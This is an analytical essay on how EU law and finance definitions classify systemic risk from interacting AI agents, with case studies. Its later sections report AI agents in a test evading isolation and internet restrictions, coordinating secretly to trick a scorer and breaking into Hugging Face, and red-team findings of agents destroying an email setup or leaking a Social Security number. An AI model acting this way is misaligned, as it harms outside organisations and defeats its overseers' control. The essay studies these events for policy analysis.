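Suppose battery agents in all 27 EU countries follow the same European electricity price, charge their batteries at the same time and leave a fifth of homes without power for a day. The impact on the Union market would plainly be significant. But the agents run on ten small general-purpose models, each from a different provider. Every model was trained below the threshold, and none is close to the most advanced.

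The definition arguably excludes this blackout. Buying electricity when it is cheap takes no high-impact capability, and the risk would be the same with advanced models, so it isn't specific to them. On this argument, none of the ten models counts as having systemic risk, so none of their providers has to assess such risks or use the part of the Code that lists interactions.

The best argument that the definition does cover such harm is that high-impact capabilities only have to match those of the most advanced models. A small model might therefore qualify by operating autonomously as well as they do, even if it is worse at everything else. Article 3(65) also refers to "models" and "their reach" in the plural, which could mean the combined reach of all ten.

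The Code offers some support for this broader view. Samwald and colleagues define a source of systemic risk as a factor that may give rise to it "alone or in combination with other factors". They want providers to consider both a model and the software around it, and to interpret the chapter by its purpose as technology changes. The Commission could then use its power to designate models by their impact. One criterion is whether a model has 10,000 registered business users.

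This argument works fairly well if a single small model runs most of the fleets. The Commission could designate that model, and its provider would then have to consider how its agents interact. The argument also helps if only one fleet in ten runs on an advanced model, because that model's provider has to consider the other nine fleets, although the risk counts as systemic only if the advanced model raises it.

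The case for covering the blackout is much weaker if ten small models each run a tenth of the fleets. The Commission designates models one at a time, and no single model here causes the blackout alone. Switching off any one of them wouldn't prevent it either. The Code doesn't extend coverage to these models, because it applies only to providers whose models already count as having systemic risk. According to Hacker and colleagues, the guidelines of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, also treat high-impact capabilities as specific or unique to the most advanced models. The reading that excludes the blackout is therefore stronger.

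### Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, imposes duties for systemic risk without defining the term. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU to assess at least four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and well-being.

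Suppose 10,000 agents on a large social network, all running on small models, repeat one another's false claim about polling stations until millions of people have seen it. The models' providers have no systemic-risk duties under the AI Act. But the company that runs the network has to assess this risk under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which covers risks from the use of a service as well as from its design, regardless of how advanced the models are. Because the duty falls on the network's operator, nobody has to work out how much harm each agent caused.

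The duty does not cover a network with 44 million users or a power grid. Under the AI Act, a very large platform that builds an AI model into its service is presumed to meet the corresponding AI rules if it meets the platform rules, unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues warn that this presumption works only if the platform assesses the combined effects of the model and its own recommendation system.

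Palumbo argues in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (*Technology and Regulation*, 2026) that the two laws have similar notions of systemic risk. Both rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so "in the Union" and "on the Union market" may mean much the same. The phrase "society as a whole" also makes the AI Act's list of protected interests almost open-ended. Even if Palumbo is right about the interests, the laws oblige different parties to act, and this determines whether anyone has to assess the agents on the network.

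### A definition that includes several models

Hacker and colleagues propose a broader conception, with four criteria drawn from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems:

- the harm affects a large part of a system;
- it includes collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms;
- it may be irreversible;
- complex connections let it cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict.

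The second criterion suits interacting agents well, and the battery outage meets it. But the outage does not meet the irreversibility criterion, and Hacker and colleagues give no rule for a harm that meets only some of the criteria.

They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise.

1. **Single-model:** many applications depend on one model, so its biased answers affect hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
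2. **Multi-model:** several models fail together because of similar data or designs, or because they are connected. This level includes parallel or coordinated failures among many agents.
3. **Model-platform:** a platform amplifies what a model produces. Their example is the chatbot Grok, which produced intimate images without people's consent at scale on the social network X.
4. **Model-institution:** a public body or financial institution builds a model into its decisions, as when predictive policing turns past bias into decisions about where to send officers.

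The battery outage belongs to the first level if all ten fleets use the same model and to the second if each uses a different one. The district loses the same amount of power in both cases, so the levels help to find the cause but don't measure the harm.

To compare their conception with the two laws, Hacker and colleagues apply all three to the same cases.

| Case | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Their own conception |
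|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered, as harm to fundamental rights | Covered in their view, although evidence that advanced models are more biased is mixed | Systemic |
| Hallucinations, or false statements by AI models | Covered if a very large platform or search engine uses the model | Doubtful, because more advanced models make fewer false statements | Generally systemic |
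| Climate and environmental damage | Can be covered through its effects on health and rights | Covered in their view, because advanced models use disproportionate resources | Systemic |

Hallucination shows most clearly how the word "specific" narrows the definition. In one cited study, GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 40 percent and the newer GPT-4 had a rate of 29 percent. GPT-4 would therefore pose a greater risk per answer only if each of its false statements did at least 38 percent more harm. That is possible, since people may believe a better-written falsehood more readily, but it would be hard to prove. Without such proof, false statements would not count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, even if they misled millions of people.

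These cases are good evidence that the Act's definition is too narrow, but they don't test the proposed alternative on interacting agents. Hacker and colleagues list interactions between agents among the risks that both laws overlook, but a single, widely used model could cause the harm in any of their three cases. They don't work through a case like that of the ten weak models, each harmless alone.

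### A flexible category

Carey doubts that better wording would be enough. He argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do, so the category stays flexible but gives companies little guidance. The definition of high-impact capabilities, for example, compares models with whichever are most advanced at the time. Hacker and colleagues point out that a model can lose its classification when a better one appears, even though its own risks haven't changed.

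The uncertainty also gives companies influence over the definition. Providers helped draft the Code, and they carry out the assessments themselves. Carey expects them to favour risks that they can measure with technical tests. Risks from interaction are harder to measure this way, because a provider can test its own model far more easily than a market full of its competitors' agents.

Carey's third objection concerns the Act's distinction between models and systems. A model can't do anything until someone builds it into a system, such as an app or an agent. The Act puts systemic-risk duties on model providers, while many systems built on the same models are subject only to transparency requirements. Carey says that any system containing a systemically risky model necessarily carries that risk. This goes too far, because a spelling tutor built on such a model may have no access to anything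 dangerous. The battery fleets show the opposite problem, in which the systems together create a risk that none of their models has. Carey's example of a model below the threshold that becomes dangerous as part of critical infrastructure supports his view better.

Palumbo asks what the word "system" refers to. A risk could be systemic because it stems from a large technical system or because it threatens a social one, such as public debate. He includes both but puts more weight on the second, since any risk assessment would have to consider where a risk comes from. His reading makes it easier to cover harm from interacting agents, because a blackout threatens society however many models contributed to it. But Palumbo finds that the laws don't specify which social systems they protect, and that no accepted theory explains how digital technology endangers them. The requirement of high-impact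 capabilities also still applies under his reading.

### Who would have to act?

The best defence of the Act is that a legal duty has to fall on someone, and a model provider is a good choice because regulators can identify it and it can test and change its model. Such duties can also be precise. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), for example, interprets a part of the Code that requires each provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. In the blackout with ten small models, no company would be the obvious one to assign these responsibilities, because each provider could truthfully say that its model was harmless alone.

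This is a good reason to limit who has duties, but not what counts as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues recommend separating the two. The Act could recognise that small models create systemic risks and still apply its strictest duties only above a threshold, to spare small firms or concentrate enforcement. Authorities could then record the ten-model blackout as systemic even if no model provider had broken a rule.

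The law could also place duties on the operator of the shared environment, as the Digital Services Act already does, or on the company that builds or runs the agents. In the battery region, the first would be the grid operator. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, criticise the AI Act for making only model providers address the risks of misuse, while agent providers have just general cybersecurity duties. Carey warns that more duties for companies that build or run agents could overburden small firms and scatter responsibility. Neither an operator nor such a company would be available in every case, since agents can also meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge.

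European Commission guidance from 2026 moves slightly towards treating several agents together. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a set of answers the Commission had updated by May, confirms that the existing rules cover agents. It adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating the model as a systemic risk, and it refers providers to the Code's entry on interactions. The Commission calls these views preliminary and doesn't explain how to treat a risk that arises only between models.

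The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems go further, but they concern a separate part of the Act, which regulates systems by their use in fields such as policing and access to essential services. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft treats several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The rule also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

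In the welfare scenario by Darius and colleagues, the agents of several authorities together label an honest applicant as a fraud risk. The draft rule could treat those agents as one system, even if each contributed only part of the judgement. The high-risk duties for public benefits apply from December 2027. The rule would probably not treat the ten battery fleets as one system, because they have separate owners, don't coordinate, and don't produce outputs that feed into a decision about any person.

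## How do the definitions classify real incidents?

Real incidents are harder to classify than the invented battery outage because their facts can be disputed. The four considered here are a stock market crash, a cloud computing failure, a laboratory test of AI agents, and an attack by AI agents on another company. The finance definitions refer to banks and markets, so applying them to the last three incidents means replacing "bank" with "service" or "organisation".

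### The Flash Crash: does a fall of a few minutes count?

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The CFTC and SEC, the two federal agencies that regulate these markets, published a joint reconstruction, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds an analysis of records that show which account made each trade.

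At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's selling program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Under this rule, an eightfold rise in volume makes the program sell eight times as fast, even if the extra volume is only other traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

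At first, fast trading firms and other buyers absorbed the sales. Some were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, and this selling spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost 5.1 percent, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then stabilised, and by 3:08 most had returned to normal.

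The harm came from interaction between traders, because the selling program did little damage while others were willing to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, didn't cause the crash but made it worse by selling to the last buyers at each price before slower traders could.

Whether the event was negative depends on the aggregation rule. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Suppose an investor had placed an automatic order to sell if the price fell, and it sold $10,000 worth of shares for $4,000. Unless the exchange cancels the trade, the buyer gains the $6,000 that the investor loses. This trade counts as zero under the net rule and as a $6,000 loss under the loss rule.

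The hardest question is how large an event must be to count as systemic. De Bandt and Hartmann's definition covers the crash, because a fall in one market made others crash and the definition sets no minimum duration. The Group of Ten's proposal probably doesn't cover it, because it requires that damage to the wider economy be likely. Kirilenko and colleagues describe the crash as "a systemic event for the entire U.S financial market", but they also think such events probably have little effect on how well markets allocate resources and risks. Both statements can be true only if a systemic event can be brief and do little lasting damage.

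There are two good reasons to count it anyway. A price recovery doesn't compensate people who sold at the bottom. And prices may have recovered partly because the exchange paused trading, so a definition that excluded reversible events could classify the same collapse differently depending on whether a safeguard worked. The short duration belongs in the description of the event's severity, where readers can compare it with the months or years a banking crisis may last.

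Here too, the size of the loss depends on where the system ends. The E-mini lost about 5% of its value, but some individual securities traded at a small fraction of their earlier prices.

### The AWS outage: are two update programs agents?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region disrupted customers for about fourteen and a half hours. According to InfoQ (2025), the failure affected most services in the region, which is AWS's most popular.

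AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the disruption began. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services need. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS updates the addresses automatically. One program, the Planner, writes new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. The copies work independently so that one can carry on if another fails.

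That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had installed a much newer list, and the slow Enactor overwrote it with its older list. The second Enactor then ran a routine clean-up that deleted old lists, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB without an address, and the Enactors couldn't repair the damage, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

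The two automated processes therefore interfered with each other. The newer list would have stayed in place if the slow Enactor had stopped, and the old list would have survived if the second Enactor had stopped before its clean-up. Each was necessary for the failure and neither was sufficient, as when exactly six battery fleets charge. AWS had added extra copies of the Enactor to make the system more reliable, but this failure couldn't have happened without a second copy.

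It is less clear that the Enactors are agents. They observe the state of the address system and change it towards a goal, which makes them agents under this reference's definition. The scope statement by Darius and colleagues would also include them. But their taxonomy covers only probabilistic agents, and it excludes type I emergence, where they place the faults of technical systems. They add that the same structures occur in computer systems made entirely of deterministic agents, which seems to describe the Enactors well.

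However, their explanation of "probabilistic" leaves some room for argument. They call an agent probabilistic if its many possible states and outside influences make the outcome of its actions unpredictable. An Enactor follows fixed rules, but nobody could have predicted the delay that made its old list dangerous. If unpredictable timing is enough, the Enactors count as probabilistic, but so does almost any program on a busy network, and the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic agents would exclude very little.

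The missing address accounts for only the first three hours. AWS also rents out virtual servers, which run on physical machines. To start a new virtual server, a management program needs a current lease on the physical machine, which is a kind of short-term registration. These leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the management programs tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

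A made-up example shows why waiting didn't help. Suppose a program can process 100 renewals a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. It can clear a queue of 1,000 requests, but with 5,000 it renews the first 1,000 and then spends its time on expired requests, while new attempts wait behind them and expire too. Like the reserve in the battery region, the program works well up to a limit and then fails. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this failure, and its engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart the programs.

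Another backlog then caused new virtual servers to start without working network connections. Automatic health checks marked some of them as faulty and took usable capacity out of service. Server launches returned to normal at 10:36 a.m., more than eight hours after DynamoDB recovered.

This sequence fits de Bandt and Hartmann's narrow sense well, because services that had been working failed after another service did. In the first stage, DynamoDB resembles the hub described by Cecchetti and colleagues, since every service that used it lost it at the same moment. The later stages are closer to contagion, because one service's backlog caused problems in the next.

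The outage was large within the region but not total. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. But a boundary around Northern Virginia would leave out some of the harm. In every AWS region, customers of a data analysis service couldn't run queries with one kind of login for about an hour and a half, because the software looked up user groups in Northern Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal also failed for hours. Signal's users had no contract with AWS, and many probably didn't know they depended on it.

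### Agents of Chaos: evidence or an instance?

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Of the six agents the paper names, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one chat server and ran on the language model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira shared another and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail and found at least ten significant security breaches. The paper describes eleven cases in detail.

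Several of the failures needed only one AI agent and a person. In the first case, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after several exchanges, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its whole email setup. The owner had to reinstall it, and the secret was still on the email provider's server. In another case, another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number but disclosed it when someone asked for the full email that contained it.

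Other failures required at least two agents. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and agents shared defamatory claims with each other. The researchers made four attempts to see whether agents would waste resources in endless loops, and two of the attempts used conversations or message relays between agents. Hammond and colleagues' condition would exclude the failures of Ash and Jarvis, which arose with a single AI system, but not the failures that spread between agents.

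If people count as agents, the deleted-email case also involved interaction. The researcher rejected Ash's first suggestions and kept pressing, so her behaviour depended on its replies. The failure still wasn't systemic, because it broke only one email setup.

Ash was one of four agents on its server, so a quarter of the agents there lost email. But the server is a poor choice of system, just as a single house with a blown fuse would be, because nobody outside the laboratory relies on it.

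The study is therefore evidence about systemic risk, not an instance of it. Definitions of systemic risk cover events that may happen, and a test can show that one step towards such an event is possible. Shapira and colleagues say that a single counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, and that they didn't try to estimate failure rates.

This limits what the study can show about larger systems. Moltbook, a social network for AI, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. If an unsafe practice spread there as it did in the laboratory, the harm might be large. But a few cases among six agents are too few to estimate how often that would happen. People also started most of the agents' actions in the study, and the agents rarely acted on their own initiative even when told to. A practice that spreads only when people prompt the agents would probably spread more slowly.

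The test wasn't completely sealed either. Ash's public post on Moltbook about the deleted email revealed that the secret existed. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The harm was trivial, but the accusation shows that agents inside and outside a test can affect each other.

### The attack on Hugging Face: which system failed?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, cooperated through an unauthorised message board, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis in *Brief independent investigation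 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally, while the released model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

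The agents had a common reason to cheat. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. A shared model and shared frustration with these tasks could explain why many agents separately looked for shortcuts, but not why they divided the labour, with some searching for credentials while others looked for weaknesses or coordinated the work. Agents also influenced one another's decisions. When one hesitated because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

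The attack may not have needed many agents. OpenAI says that cooperation made the agents far more capable than any one of them might have been alone. But single agents took some of the most important steps. One gained control of a customer's application on another cloud platform, Modal, though it may have used access that other agents had found first. As with the battery outage, whether the attack needed many agents depends on how one describes the harm. One agent might have been enough for "a break-in at an outside company", but probably not for an intrusion by hundreds of agents over several days.

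Removing one agent would probably have made little difference. When OpenAI unintentionally cleared an earlier message board in July while repairing its systems, the agents soon created another. Most agents were therefore replaceable, like any one of the ten battery fleets.

The sign is easier to settle here than in the other cases, because Hugging Face suffered a break-in and the agents didn't improve their scores. Many of the agents had already found the expected answers by cheating but believed that a check in the scorer would reject them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check.

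The boundary is the most difficult of the four questions, because the incident looks different at each level.

| System | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The test | Agents that should have worked alone shared answers and methods, so their results revealed little about what each could do |
| OpenAI | Agents gained full control of a research cluster, but customer data and products were unaffected |
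| Hugging Face | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data |
| The wider software supply | Agents obtained credentials that might have let them alter shared code, but OpenAI's summary of the damage includes no altered software reaching users |

The test failed almost completely as a measure of individual ability. Under the taxonomy by Darius and colleagues, this is a technical failure because the effect stays inside the agents' own system. An outage on 4 July, when the agents used an internal OpenAI service so heavily that it became unavailable, is also a technical failure. The break-in at Hugging Face falls into a different class because it harmed an outside organisation, even though all three effects came from the same behaviour.

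Hugging Face is the best system for judging the harm that occurred, because it suffered the attack and had no part in the test. But a boundary around it alone would be too narrow, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached other outside companies. The wider software supply chain is the right system for judging how much worse the incident could have been, because developers build on what others publish, and altered files could have harmed people who had never heard of the test.

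Under de Bandt and Hartmann's definition, the attack would be a weak event. Trouble spread from one organisation to another, but OpenAI's account describes stolen data and credentials, not the failure of Hugging Face as a company or a service. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which suggests it sees the attack mainly as evidence of greater danger to come.

### The verdicts

The table uses the boundaries that seem most reasonable for each case: the American securities market, the AWS region, the laboratory and Hugging Face. The second column applies the scope statement by Darius and colleagues and notes where their other wording changes the result. The "narrow" and "broad" columns use de Bandt and Hartmann's two senses and include only strong events.

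| Incident | Darius and colleagues | Finance, narrow sense | Finance, broad sense | Article 3(65) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Systemic | Systemic, if a fall of a few minutes is a crash | Same | Not covered: no general-purpose AI model |
| AWS outage | Systemic; the taxonomy probably excludes it because the programs are deterministic | Systemic, by analogy with banks | Same | Not covered: no general-purpose AI model |
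| Agents of Chaos | Not systemic, but evidence of possible mechanisms | Not systemic | Not systemic | Not an instance, but evidence about possible sources of risk |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Unclear, because the share of the company affected is unknown; systemic under the later definition if serious damage was possible | Not systemic: a weak event | Not systemic | The risk is probably covered; the incident alone falls short |

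The two senses from finance classify all of these incidents the same way, because in each case something passed from one participant to another. They would classify an incident differently only if it were a common shock, such as a faulty update that shut down many hospitals at once.

The Hugging Face attack is most complicated to classify under Article 3(65). The risk is plausibly specific to very advanced capabilities, since the main model was highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A significant impact on the Union market and spread across the value chain are harder to show from the known damage. OpenAI didn't intend to release the main model, so the model had no value chain of products through which a flaw could spread.

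But the article defines a risk, and an incident can reveal a risk without causing the full harm. Loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks are two of the four risks that signatories to the Code of Practice must always assess. The attack is strong evidence of both risks, even if the damage to the European market was small.

That classification may not last. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Under the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, the risk would stop counting as systemic once weaker models could carry out the same attack just as easily.

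### Missing facts and different definitions

A disagreement about how to classify an incident comes from missing facts if a complete record of the incident would settle it. If people would still disagree after seeing that record, the cause is the definition.

More data wouldn't settle whether the Flash Crash was systemic. The records already show the time of each E-mini trade to the second, and the disagreement is over whether a fall of a few minutes is long enough to count. Data are still missing on how much high-frequency traders weakened the market by making it costlier for other firms to keep trading. Kirilenko and colleagues couldn't estimate that cost directly because the CFTC ended academic access to the data after they published their first results. An estimate would help assign responsibility, but it wouldn't change the fact that the crash came from interaction.

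The AWS case has both problems. The company's summary gives the timing of the failures to the minute, but not the number of customers affected or the money they lost. Those figures would help determine how severe the outage was, but not whether an Enactor is an agent. Shapira and colleagues, for example, use "AI agent" only for systems powered by a language model, so no Enactor could qualify under their definition, however much harm it caused.

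A longer version of Agents of Chaos with thousands of agents could estimate how often unsafe practices spread, which would make the evidence much more useful for predicting harm outside the laboratory. The events of the original two-week study would still count as systemic only if one accepts a chat server with four agents as the system.

The most important missing facts concern the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. According to Greenblatt, they didn't assess the extent of the security breach or check OpenAI's own report. Their findings about the agents' behaviour that week rest on about 1,300 transcripts and are fairly strong. The account of the damage to OpenAI's own systems has no such independent support, and part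 of that damage happened after 13 July.

An experiment could also help settle how much of the attack came from interaction. Researchers could give the same tasks to agents in a sealed copy of the environment, once with a message board and once with no way to communicate. Cooperation would matter less than OpenAI believes if the isolated agents got just as far, but the case that interaction mattered would be much stronger if only the groups succeeded.

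Investigators need to choose which system to assess before they know which facts to collect, and more facts wouldn't show which one to choose. To judge the harm to Hugging Face, they need to know what share of its servers the agents reached and whether its services stopped. To judge the harm to the software supply, they need to know whether the agents altered any files and, if so, who downloaded them.
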